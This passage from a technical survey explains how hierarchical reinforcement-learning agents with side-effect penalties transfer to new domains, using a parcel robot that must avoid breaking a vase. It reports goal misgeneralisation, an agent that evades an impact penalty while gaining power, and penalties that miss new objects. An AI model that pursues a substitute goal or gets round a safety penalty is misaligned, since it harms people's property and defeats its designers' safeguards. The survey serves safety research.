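A reused safe agent generally did as well as one trained from scratch, except on the last task, where training a new one let the task agent finish sooner and score slightly higher. Reuse is more practical than the ordinary penalty in one respect, because the frozen safe agent needs a measure of damage only during its original training, while the ordinary penalty needs one at every step of the new task.

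The evidence is weaker than it may look from the table. Miret and colleagues ran no agent without any protection, so we can't tell from their comparison how much damage the safe agent prevented. They also picked the best policy from each run by its speed on the same 100 levels, which makes the results look better than they are. Finally, the rules of the world and the kind of damage stayed the same when the goal and the layout changed. In the parcel robot example, the safe agent learned about vases on one errand and helped on another errand among the same sort of vases.

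### More training levels, more side effects

AUP has had no comparable test, because the main SafeLife experiments scored agents on the levels they had trained on. The second experiment by Turner and colleagues comes closer. It compared training on 8, 16, 32 and unlimited levels, where unlimited meant a new level every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels.

At each number of levels, even the worst version of AUP did less damage than an agent without a penalty. Part of the rise in side effects may come from the auxiliary reward, which compresses the whole board into a single number. Turner and colleagues suspected that one number could not represent so many levels. With 16 numbers and unlimited levels, AUP could still cut side effects substantially without losing reward.

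Data collection may also have contributed. The levels shared a fixed total of 100,000 random steps, so each level got 12,500 steps when there were 8 levels but only 3,125 when there were 32. A designer who adds training offices should therefore expect to need more data for the auxiliary values as well.

### Describing the world from the agent's position

A worker can avoid side effects in a new office only if it recognises the situations that call for caution. If the robot memorised its detour as a list of squares, it will break the vase when the vase stands in the upper row, where the detour runs. Klissarov and colleagues write that options can remain useful in similar but unseen conditions if the agent has suitable representations.

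In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto proposed learning options in agent-space, a set of features that keep the same meaning from task to task. In their test environment, Lightworld, an agent passes through a series of rooms with keys, locks and doors. It senses how near each kind of object is in each of four directions, which gives 12 numbers whatever the shape of the room. Options learned from these features transferred to new tasks, and they worked best alongside options learned from the full state of the current task.

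If the parcel robot had a sensor for vases, it could learn to step aside whenever a vase is directly ahead. This rule would protect the vase in both offices, but not a fish tank, which the robot has no sensor for.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) replaces hand-built sensors with predictions. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, such as gaining a piece of wood. The worker's state is the list of outcomes that would follow from every possible sequence of k actions. Two places in different tasks give the worker the same state if they offer the same outcomes within k steps, so it behaves the same way in both.

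The first test used 100 small crafting tasks in which an agent gathers materials and makes a hammer. For each task, the options came from demonstrations of the other 99. Agents with these options learned faster than an agent without options for every k from 1 to 4, and k = 3 worked best. Looking four steps ahead (k = 4) did worse, probably because it split the world into more distinct situations than the demonstrations could cover.

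The second test used 100 Lightworld tasks with two to five rooms. The options made no difference in two-room tasks and helped most in five-room ones, where only the agents with prediction-based options earned a positive return on average. Prediction-based options also outperformed options built on the hand-designed sensors. Options learned only from two-room tasks did almost as well in larger tasks as options learned from tasks of the same size. In all these experiments, the predictions came from an oracle that was always right. A real agent would have to learn them, which Vereecken and colleagues left for later work.

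Caution transfers with the skill only if the list of outcomes includes the damage to be avoided. Without an entry for broken vases, the representation that lets the worker move between domains does not distinguish a square beside a vase from a free one, so the worker may break the vase. If "vase broken" is on the list, even k = 1 is enough in the parcel office. The robot moves right once, predicts the breakage, then goes up one square, across three and down one, and still arrives in 6 moves. Predicting damage that takes longer to unfold, such as a vase that falls after someone leaves a door open, requires a larger k.

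### When the goal or the obstacles move

An agent can also recover quickly from a change without reusing much of what it knew. In the main transfer test of *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), an agent learned to navigate four rooms to reach a goal in a doorway. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the goal to a random place in one of the rooms. Over 350 runs, the agent with learned options recovered faster than two agents without options.

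Later experiments in *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) cast doubt on reuse as the explanation. The same method tended to rely almost entirely on one option. In one example, a single option accounted for 88% of the steps and two of the four were never used. When the goal moved, the agent relearned its options completely, and when a wall blocked a hallway, it failed to recover in several of its ten runs. The improved version gives each option a learned mask that hides part of the state, so that each specialises in its own part of the map. These options stayed in the same parts of the map after the change, and the agent recovered faster.

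Relearning carries a particular risk of side effects. An option retrained without a side-effect penalty may lose the caution it had learned.

The rule for ending an option also affects how well the option transfers. *The Termination Critic* (2019) describes a method that trains options to end in predictable places. In a four-room task whose goal switched among eight locations every 20 episodes, these options were easier to reuse than an option-critic agent's options, which ended unpredictably and generalised poorly to unseen goals.

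Many systems charge the agent for ending an option, since otherwise it may switch at every step. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set this charge to the value the agent would lose by switching:

max(0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)),

where o is the current option and the second maximum runs over all the others. With λ = 1, the parcel robot values the detour at 14 and the short route at 6, so the charge for abandoning the detour is 8. If a cupboard now blocks the upper row and the value of the detour falls below 6, the charge drops to 0 and the robot is free to switch, in this case to the route that breaks the vase.

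The idea was tested on agents steering a simulated ball through a maze. After 250 episodes, either the goal or the obstacles were moved, and the agents went on learning.

| Success rate | Fixed charge | Charge that shrinks as the option runs | Charge equal to the value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal moved, next 10 episodes | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Goal moved, next 250 episodes | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Obstacles moved, next 10 episodes | 87% | 74% | 100% |
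| Obstacles moved, next 250 episodes | 99% | 96% | 99.9% |

All three methods eventually recovered, but the early results vary widely, with only ten runs per method. Early episodes matter most for a robot in a real office, and even the best method failed about half of them after the goal moved. Ammoura and colleagues note that old value estimates may persist for a while after a change, so the penalty can keep an option running when it should stop.

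### Separating where the agent goes from what places are worth

The successor representation splits an agent's values into two parts that can change independently. It records M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in s′. If the rewards change, the agent can recompute its values without relearning M.

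With γ = 1, the parcel robot's short route visits the vase's square once and the detour never does. If the designer puts a penalty of 10 on that square, the value of the short route immediately becomes 6 and that of the detour 14. If the vase stands in the upper row instead, the designer moves the penalty there, and the values become 16 and 4. This works because only the rewards have changed. A new wall would make M wrong because it would change where each policy leads.

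M also goes out of date when the policy changes, and a new goal usually requires a new policy. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (Yu and Lengyel, 2026) reduces this problem by computing visits over whole options as well as single moves. The best way through a room may differ from task to task, but passing through its doorway is useful in most of them.

Agents in a four-room grid learned to reach a goal 10 steps away, then a second goal 18 steps from the same start. Transfer was measured by the number of episodes needed for each goal, relative to an agent that carried nothing over. Over 20 runs, the hierarchical agent transferred better than the ordinary one (p = 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred experiments). Its record of visits also changed less between the two goals. The advantage remained when the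 agent had to build its options as it learned (p = 0.026). The grids were small, and the strongest results came from tasks with the same dynamics.

Yu and Lengyel also combined their method with a library of old policies. The agent scores every policy in the library under the new reward and, in each state, takes the action with the highest score. The combination learned faster than either method alone. If the new reward included a side-effect penalty, the agent could choose its more careful policies without retraining them, though nobody seems to have tried this.

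### A procedure for the move

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for moving a hierarchical agent to a new domain together with its penalty and limits. The procedure below combines the results above with reasoning about the parts they don't cover.

The designer first lists which of the goal, layout, objects and dynamics differ between the two domains, then decides which parts of the agent to keep.

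| Part | New goal | New layout | New objects | New dynamics | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | retrain | retrain | retrain | retrain | experiments for goals and layouts, reasoning for the rest |
| Workers | keep | keep if their state is relative to the agent | retrain with the objects visible | retrain | experiments for task success, mostly reasoning for damage |
| Termination rules | keep, but let the manager interrupt | adjust | check | adjust | experiments with moved goals and obstacles, reasoning for the rest |
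| Auxiliary values | keep | keep if learned on many layouts, otherwise relearn | relearn | relearn | reasoning, with indirect support from SARL |
| Baseline | keep | keep | choose again if the objects move by themselves | choose again | reasoning from gridworld tests |
| Thresholds | reset | recalculate time limits | recalculate damage limits | recalculate both | reasoning |

In an experiment by Colaço Carr and colleagues, skills trained with a penalty still spared the plants under a new reward. This is the best evidence for keeping workers when only the goal changes. Auxiliary values can also be kept in that case because they don't depend on the task reward.

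In a new layout, outdated auxiliary values can be worse than none. Suppose the robot's values refer to particular squares, and the vase in the second office stands in the upper row. Under the old values, there is a penalty of 10λ for the square in the lower row where the first office's vase stood, and no penalty in the upper row. With λ = 1, the robot values the short route at 6 and the detour at 14, so it takes the detour and breaks the vase. With λ = 0, it would have gone straight to the desk and broken nothing. The designer should therefore update the auxiliary values before raising λ, because a higher λ would increase the penalty on the wrong square.

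Thresholds can also fail without an obvious sign. On the first office's slippery floor, where the wheels slip on one move in ten, the detour met the 8-move limit on 96% of trips. If the wheels slip on one move in five, the detour meets the limit on only 80% of trips, while the short route still succeeds on 99%. A worker that requires a 95% success rate then rejects the detour and takes the short route through the vase. Raising the limit to 10 moves increases the detour's success rate to 97%.

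The last step is to set λ. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on one SafeLife task and used them on three others, and the penalty reduced side effects on all of them, though by very different amounts. Miret and colleagues also used one set of weights for all four of their tasks. But with the fixed weight that Tomilin and colleagues tested, agents exceeded the cost budget on most robot tasks at the harder levels. A λ tuned on an earlier task is therefore a reasonable guess within the same family of tasks, but a poor one when the agent has more chances to do damage in the new domain.

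A designer has reason to start λ above its old value when moving to a new domain and lower it as evidence comes in, because a robot that does too little is easier to correct than one that has broken something. No experiment described here tested this schedule during a move. It is compatible with the rising λ that Turner and colleagues used in training, since a designer can raise λ slowly while the agent retrains in a simulator and then begin real use at a high value.

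The designer is less likely to skip the useful range if each cut to λ is small and proportional. In the carpeted office where the detour has a charge of 8, the robot takes the detour only when λ is between 1 and 1.75. Starting from 5 and cutting λ by a fifth each time gives 4, 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64, and at 1.64 the robot delivers the parcel and spares the vase. Cuts of this size cannot miss any range whose top is more than 1.25 times its bottom. The designer should stop at the first value that gets the parcel delivered, because they would learn that a further cut went too far only when the robot broke a vase.

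## How the methods fail when the domain changes

A fault is obvious when a robot stands still in its new office, but harder to notice when the robot still delivers the parcel or moves smoothly to the wrong place. These less noticeable faults can arise in the manager's subgoals, the cues a worker follows, the penalty and its baseline, the limits on each subtask, or the idea of damage that the penalty was meant to capture.

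### Subgoals that the worker cannot reach

A manager with a fixed list of subgoals can pick only those a designer put there. Many newer managers instead use a generative model, a neural network that proposes new states resembling those in its training data. Some of the proposed states are impossible for the worker to reach.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, divide unreachable proposed states into two kinds. In their main test environment, a grid called SwordShieldMonster, an agent has to cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. Some proposed states cannot exist, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword, so once it has picked the sword up, it cannot reach any state without it.

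Both kinds can occur in the parcel office. The robot cannot stand on the vase's square while the vase is whole, but a model trained on pictures of the office might well generate a state in which it does. A manager that accepts this state as a subgoal plans to cross the square without breaking anything. It therefore values the short route at 16, with no penalty, chooses it over the detour at 14, and sends the worker into the vase. Raising λ doesn't help, because the plan contains no damage to penalise.

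The other kind of impossible subgoal appears once the vase is broken. If the manager then sets a subgoal that requires a parcel on the desk and a whole vase in the room, the worker can deliver the parcel but never complete the subgoal. Every irreversible side effect makes some states unreachable, so an agent that does damage also gives its manager more chances to propose an impossible subgoal.

In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the proposed subgoals were states that cannot exist, and about 5% were real states that the agent could not reach. At this combined error rate of 8%, if errors are independent, a chain of three subgoals has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad subgoal, and a chain of ten has a 57% chance. The true figures may be higher, because a planner searches for short chains and an impossible state can look like a shortcut.

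Zhao and colleagues tested two planning agents, Skipper and LEAP. Skipper chooses its next subgoal from a network of candidates and can fall back on another one. LEAP commits to a single chain of subgoals, so one bad subgoal spoils the whole plan. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that the results were hard to analyse, so the team moved it to an 8-by-8 grid.

Their remedy is a feasibility evaluator, a small network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. It learns from the update

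D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to target g, and s′ is the next state. D is 0 when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends anywhere else. An impossible target never supplies the 0, so the updates keep pushing the estimate upwards. The network gives a separate probability for each number of steps, up to a maximum of 16. Adding up the first few gives the probability of arriving within any shorter time limit, and the agent rejects targets for which this is close to 0.

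The evaluator also needs examples of targets the agent cannot reach. Agents of this type usually learn by taking states they happened to reach and treating them afterwards as if they had been the targets. Most of these targets are reachable, so an evaluator trained only on them learns little about unreachable ones. Zhao and colleagues added the generator's proposals and states from other episodes of the same task. The proposals include states that cannot exist, and the other episodes include real states that are now out of reach. In the main version, half of the examples came from the same episode and a quarter from each of the added sources.

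The agents trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 grids with a difficulty of 0.4, where difficulty controls the density of the lava. They were tested on new grids with difficulties from 0.25 to 0.55, always starting at the edge furthest from the monster and without either item. Over 20 runs, Skipper and LEAP both chose unreachable subgoals less often with the evaluator and performed better on the new grids. LEAP gained more in a simpler environment where the agent starts with both items, so the only bad proposals are states that cannot exist. The best mixture of examples also differed between environments, so a designer who doesn't know which kind of bad proposal a new domain will produce has reason to include both added sources.

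The improvement applies to new layouts with the same rules. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Zhao (2025) notes that the experiments used only gridworlds and that the methods do not apply where the local dynamics are unknown or have changed. For example, an evaluator that learned distances on a dry floor would keep accepting the same subgoals on ice.

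The evaluator also doesn't check for harm, so it can accept the desk as a reachable subgoal even if the worker would hit a vase on the way. When the evaluator rejects a subgoal, the agent can request another or explore more at random, but random exploration is risky in a room full of fragile objects. The likely sign of trouble in use is a worker that keeps running out of time on certain subgoals while still completing others normally.

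### Workers that follow the wrong cue

A worker can also fail on a subgoal it can reach. Suppose the desk stood against the right-hand wall in every training office. A worker that learned to go to the desk would earn the same pseudo-reward as one that learned to go right until it meets a wall. In a new office with the desk in the middle of the row, the second worker would carry the parcel past the desk.

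*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The researchers distinguish this from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing useful. They regard goal misgeneralisation as potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can reach far worse states than an incompetent one.

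They used modified versions of simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end | the coin is anywhere | ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese is always in the top right corner | the cheese is anywhere | went to the corner |
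| Maze with a line | the goal is a yellow line | there is a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | chests outnumber keys two to one | keys outnumber chests two to one | tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests |

The third game suggests how a worker's caution could fail. If every vase in training was blue, the worker may have learned to avoid blue objects, and it would then drive through a white vase. This is only a plausible extension of the experiment, which tested goals and not side effects.

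In the fourth game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, but it pursued more keys than it could use. A hierarchical agent would probably have a worker for fetching keys. Ending that worker's subtask once the agent had a key for every closed chest would bound the subgoal and stop the worker from collecting spare keys.

This failure occurs only when training is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills and some other feature accompanies the true goal in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn that feature as a substitute goal when it is simpler than the true goal or gives more frequent feedback. They also found that different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes. In CoinRun, the network that chose actions had learned a direction, while the network that estimated values had learned a location. A designer who inspects only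 the value of an option could therefore misjudge where its worker will go.

The obvious remedy is to vary the misleading feature during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. The amount of variation needed depends on the task, and the designer has to know which feature to vary.

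More recent methods try to reduce that second burden by choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose the desk is in the middle of the row in one training office out of a hundred, and a worker heading for the wall loses 16 points there. Averaged over all the offices, the loss is 0.16 points, which ordinary training may never remove. The worker's regret in that office is 16, so a method that reduces the largest regret has to correct its behavior there.

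*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments on generated gridworlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels still misgeneralised, and current regret-based methods were more robust. Those methods did not always find the policy the theory calls for, and they can work only with levels that the training generator can produce.

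### Penalties that miss a new object

The penalty's auxiliary values also come from the old domain, so an object that was absent there may hardly affect them. Suppose a laptop now stands where the vase stood. Breaking the vase lowered attainable utility by 10, so the robot took the detour at any λ above 0.2, and the designer chose 0.3. Breaking the laptop lowers it by only 1, which means λ must now exceed 2. At 0.3, the short route is worth 16 − 0.3 = 15.7 and the detour 14, so the robot drives over the laptop.

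There is reason to expect such a drop, though no experiment described so far has measured its size. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward for attainable utility preservation (AUP) came from a network that learned to compress images of the board into one number. Training such a network on pictures of the first office does not require it to represent a laptop, so its output may be almost the same for a broken laptop as for an intact one.

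Raising λ does not reliably fix the problem. At 2.1 the robot spares the laptop, but in the carpeted office, where the detour has a penalty of 8 before weighting by λ, the robot stands still at any λ above 1.75, so no single λ works in both offices. If the detour around the laptop also crosses a carpet with a penalty of 1 or more, the robot won't choose it at any λ, because the short route has a higher reward and no larger a penalty. The robot then spares the laptop only when λ is above 16, because it doesn't move at all.

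The rule from Lekeufack and colleagues, which raises λ after each accident, would eventually correct the error, but only if someone had told the robot to count broken laptops as accidents. If each accident again adds 0.09 to λ, a robot that starts from 0.3 would break 19 laptops before it took the detour.

The opposite error, penalizing a harmless change, is easier to spot because the robot stops moving. If a paper streamer hangs across both routes and shifts the auxiliary values by 60, the penalty at λ = 0.3 is 18, which exceeds the reward for either route, so the robot stays still. A missed object shows up as a trip that ends in damage with a recorded penalty near 0. The remedy is to relearn the auxiliary values in the new domain, using examples of the new object both whole and broken. To avoid breaking real laptops, the broken examples would have to come from a simulator or from pictures.

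### Baselines in which doing nothing is harmful

A robot in the parcel office can do nothing without causing damage. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a vehicle in traffic has no such safe default, and neither does the parcel robot if it moves to a loading yard. Suppose a truck is backing towards the robot and will crush it if the robot takes one no-op. The robot can escape left into free space or right through a vase. Under the single auxiliary reward function, attainable utility is 10 if the robot still works and the vase is whole, and 0 otherwise.

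| Action | Attainable utility afterwards | Charge with the no-op as baseline | Charge with escape to the left as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 10λ |
| Escape to the left | 10 | 10λ | 0 |
| Escape through the vase | 0 | 0 | 10λ |

With the no-op as the baseline, the penalty applies only to the one harmless action. Penalizing only losses of utility removes that penalty, but breaking the vase still goes unpenalized because the baseline has no utility left to lose.

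The truck is a made-up case, but a related failure occurred in SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley's starting-state penalty helped a little on static boards but made agents destructive on boards with spawners. Good results in a static domain are therefore weak evidence that a baseline will work in a changing one.

In use, this problem shows up as a large penalty for sensible evasive moves and a robot that hesitates before making them. The remedy is a baseline that follows a safe policy, as in the last column of the table. That policy needs checking in each domain, since pulling over is a reasonable default on a road with a hard shoulder but a bad one in a tunnel that lacks a shoulder.

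Changed dynamics can also make the agent wrong about the no-op. On a ramp, the robot rolls when it does nothing. If it learned its values on a flat floor, those values are still based on a no-op that leaves it in place, so the penalty compares each action with an outcome that would not happen.

### Limits that exclude the careful plan

Suppose a cupboard in the new office lengthens the detour from 6 moves to 10. The worker keeps its old limit of 8 moves, so only the route through the vase is short enough. The worker takes that route however large the penalty is, and the parcel arrives on time.

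A limit is harmful when it rules out the careful plan but allows the careless one. A limit that ruled out every plan would be less dangerous, because the worker would have none to follow and the designer would notice.

The designer should base the move limit on the length of the careful route in the new layout, with some room for error. A limit of 10 moves is enough if the wheels never slip. If they slip on one move in ten, the agent completes the route within 12 moves on only 89% of trips, so the limit has to rise to 13, which gives 97%.

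A limit on damage depends on how damage is measured. A penalty limit of 5 ruled out breaking the vase, which has a penalty of 10, but it permits breaking the laptop, which has a penalty of 1. In this case, the designer has to correct the penalty values before the limit is useful.

Quantilizers do not need a threshold of this kind, but their guarantee also depends on the domain. Suppose the person they copy breaks something on 0.5% of trips in the old office and, with the same habits, would do so on 5% of trips in the new one. At q = 0.1, the limit on the quantilizer's breakage rate then rises from 5% to 50%. The guarantee still holds but offers little protection. New data from careful people working in the new office would restore some of that protection.

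### When the idea of damage comes apart

These repairs assume that the designer can specify what counts as damage in the new domain. But Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of a helper robot that evades AUP, has argued that the concepts used to define a goal or a safety measure can themselves break down when the domain changes. He calls this model splintering.

The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because lasting unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went with it. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart, and the patient can be walking the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. On this account, every concept outside mathematics is a collection of features that usually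 occur together, and it splinters when they no longer do.

"Low impact" groups together several properties that usually occur together. In an ordinary office, an agent that keeps its attainable utility steady also gains no new power and doesn't damage other people's belongings. But in Armstrong's helper example the agent gains power while its attainable utility stays steady, and in the laptop example it damages someone's belongings. In both cases, AUP still computes its penalty correctly, but the penalty no longer tracks what the designer cared about.

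The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes how an AI might begin. Suppose it learned to recognise happiness from pictures that have "happy" written on them when the person is smiling and "sad" when the person is not. It then sees unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word don't match. The AI can't tell from these which feature matters, but it can tell that the two can differ, so it can form one candidate goal based on faces and another based on words.

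In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on the game that Langosco and colleagues had used. Their agent, ACE, trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere. From this it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. In one version, a person chose between the candidates by looking at a picture representing each, and the agent trained on the chosen one for another 100,000 steps. In a "prudent" version, nobody chose and the agent maximised the average of the two. The test covered 50,000 levels.

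| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, a person chooses | 71.7% |

The improvement is worthwhile, but ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on levels like those in the test, which may explain part of the gap. A better sign is that ACE went back for a coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company behind it helped run the test, which covered only one game.

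The prudent version may not be prudent about side effects. Suppose the parcel robot has two candidate measures of damage, lost attainable utility (a penalty of 1 for the laptop) and broken objects (a penalty of 10). Their average is 5.5. At λ = 0.3, the short route is then worth 14.35, still more than the detour's 14, so the robot breaks the laptop. If the robot uses the larger penalty instead, the short route is worth 13 and it takes the detour. But a robot that considers many candidates and always uses the largest penalty may penalize every route heavily.

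Armstrong suggests combining candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms, which discourages the agent from sacrificing any one of them completely. He calls this a placeholder and does not expect it to work every time. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed him on candidates that directly conflict. All the evidence so far might fit equally well a person who always wants a high bank balance and one who wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Beyond that length, the two candidates conflict completely, so no compromise between them is possible.

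Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour points to it, and he accepted that strictly opposed values are very hard to combine. The reply is convincing for arbitrary reversals, since few people want their vases broken after a certain date. But some changes of domain do reverse what people want. A robot that moves from an office to a recycling plant has to break things it used to protect, and it needs some way to recognise evidence of the reversal.

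Armstrong has also written a mathematical account of model splintering, but he says it is general enough to produce easy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Extrapolation fails mainly when there are too many options and a bad choice does too much harm. He thinks the question calls for experiment more than theory. That seems right, but a designer about to move a robot to a new domain still has no test for whether extrapolation will succeed there.

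Before ACE can offer a person the choice between features that usually occur together, it needs data in which they appear separately. In CoinRun, the agent misses at most a few coins while collecting that data. In the office, it may break a laptop before there is any sign that laptops matter, unless someone supplies suitable examples beforehand.

### How one fault hides another

Moving to a new domain can disturb several parts of the agent, and one fault may then conceal another. Suppose the manager keeps proposing unreachable subgoals, so the robot stays in a corner. Because it delivers nothing and breaks nothing, λ appears to be too high. The designer lowers λ, sees no change, and later finds and repairs the subgoals. The robot now starts moving with a penalty too weak to protect anything. A worker that runs to the wall instead of the desk can conceal a fault in the same way, because it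 may never pass the laptop beside the desk until someone retrains it to stop at the desk.

When two faults occur together, repairing only one can also appear to do nothing. In the office with the cupboard, suppose the laptop is on the short route and the 10-move detour crosses a carpet with a penalty of 2. The laptop should have a penalty of 10, but the old values give it 1. As before, the worker takes the route with the smallest penalty among those that meet its time limit.

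| Time limit | Charge for the laptop | Routes that meet the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moves | 1 | short route only | breaks the laptop |
| 10 moves | 1 | both | breaks the laptop, since 1 is less than 2 |
| 8 moves | 10 | short route only | breaks the laptop |
| 10 moves | 10 | both | takes the detour, since 2 is less than 10 |

Changing λ has no effect in any row, because it multiplies both penalties equally. The robot still breaks the laptop if the designer only extends the time limit or only corrects the penalty for breaking it. Making both changes solves the problem, but a designer who tries them one at a time, and undoes each one when it fails, won't discover this.

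## Testing an agent before it is used in the new domain

The person who decides whether the parcel robot may start work in a new office may know nothing about how it learned. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a buyer who receives a finished agent from a supplier and can only give it observations and record its actions. A trip fails if the agent doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds the buyer's safety budget. Both conditions are necessary, because a robot could avoid all damage by staying still, or deliver on time by driving through the vase. One agent in the paper, a simulated four-legged robot trained without a safety constraint, failed its task on only 1.5% of trips but exceeded the safety budget on 99.8%.

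### Changing one thing at a time

If a tester changes the layout, the objects and the floor together and the robot breaks a vase, the tester cannot tell which part of the agent to repair. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its tests for robot arms from single changes to a task the robot has already learned. The sequence below applies this idea to a hierarchical agent. The tester first runs the robot in its old office as a reference, and returns it to that office before each of the first four changes.

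| Change | Example | Part of the agent it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | the vase stands in the upper row | the workers' routes, their time limits, and auxiliary values tied to particular squares |
| Objects | a laptop replaces the vase | the penalty, and what the workers observe |
| Dynamics | the floor is slippery, or a trolley moves by itself | the baseline, the time limits and the estimates of which subgoals are reachable |
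| Goal | the desk stands away from the wall | the manager's subgoals and the cues the workers follow |
| Combinations | a laptop on a slippery floor | faults that hide one another, and limits that subtasks share |

A good result on a test of one kind of change is weak evidence that an agent will cope with another kind. Gao and colleagues compared several robot-control models and found that those that coped well with one visual change tended to cope with other visual changes, with an average correlation of 0.84. Between different categories of change, the correlation was 0.02. They had few models to compare, but GS and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of change in a single agent. Their simulated car, trained with a safety constraint, failed on 4.6% of trips in normal conditions. Reducing the car's mass and friction by a quarter raised the failure rate to 5.3%, while sensor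 noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range raised it to 74%.

New objects are worth testing more than once. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generation model to predict how a robot would perform after different changes, then checked the predictions with real trials. Performance fell most when the object to be handled changed and least when extra objects were added to the background. In many of the predicted failures, the robot reached for a more familiar object than the one it was told to handle. A simulator like this also lets testers repeat tests that could break a laptop without damaging a real one.

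An object can also differ in ways the robot cannot see. Gao and colleagues list hidden fragility as a separate kind of change, but neither set of their trials includes it. In the office, the tester could replace the vase with one that looks the same but cracks at a lighter touch. The robot would still deliver the parcel, so the tester would detect the difference only by counting damage.

Four kinds of change give eleven combinations: six pairs, four triples and all four together. A tester who cannot test them all should start with the combinations that will occur in the new office.

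### Scoring the damage

The agent's own penalty is a poor score for these tests, because it stays low when the robot breaks something to which the penalty gives too little weight, such as the laptop. Training also reduces the recorded penalty, so a low penalty may show only that training worked. The score should come from a measure that was not used in training, as in SafeLife and *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In an office, someone who works there could compare photographs from before and after each trip and put a price on every change, including changes nobody had listed beforehand.

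GS and colleagues meet this standard only in part. Two of their four training methods penalised the same cost signal that the test later counted, so the results don't show whether those agents avoid other kinds of damage. The results also depend heavily on the chosen budget. They trained the constrained agents to keep their average cost to 25 but tested them with a budget of 100 per trip. For one navigation agent under small disturbances, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

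Every damage score needs two reference points. The first is the damage that occurs when the tester leaves the robot switched off in the same office for the same length of time. If a cleaner knocks over the vase in 3% of these switched-off trials, a robot whose trips end with a broken vase 3% of the time may have done no harm.

The second is an agent trained the same way but without the penalty, which shows how much damage the penalty prevented. The navigation task in *CORE-RL* allows such a comparison because GS and colleagues trained the same algorithm with and without a safety constraint.

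| Sensor noise | Constraint in training | Task failed | Budget exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| None | yes | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | no | 2.1% | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| 5% | yes | 31.0% | 11.2% | 38.9% |

With clear sensors, the constraint prevented about five violations in six. With noisy sensors, it prevented just over half, and the constrained agent failed more often overall because it so often missed its goal. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

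A fall in damage can also be misleading. When GS and colleagues added 10% sensor noise to the car trained without a constraint, its violations fell from 19.5% to 13.8%, but its task failure rate rose from 0% to 81%.

### Isolating the hierarchy

Testing two more agents shows whether the hierarchy itself causes the damage. One is a flat agent with the same penalty and penalty weight but no subtasks. The other has the same hierarchy but no bounds on its subgoals. Suppose λ is 1 and the full agent's worker must reach the desk within 8 moves. Each row of the table introduces one fault.

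| Fault | Full agent | Bounds removed | Flat agent, same penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cupboard lengthens the detour to 10 moves | breaks the vase | spares it | spares it | breaks it |
| The only carrying skill takes the short route | breaks the vase | breaks it | spares it | breaks it |
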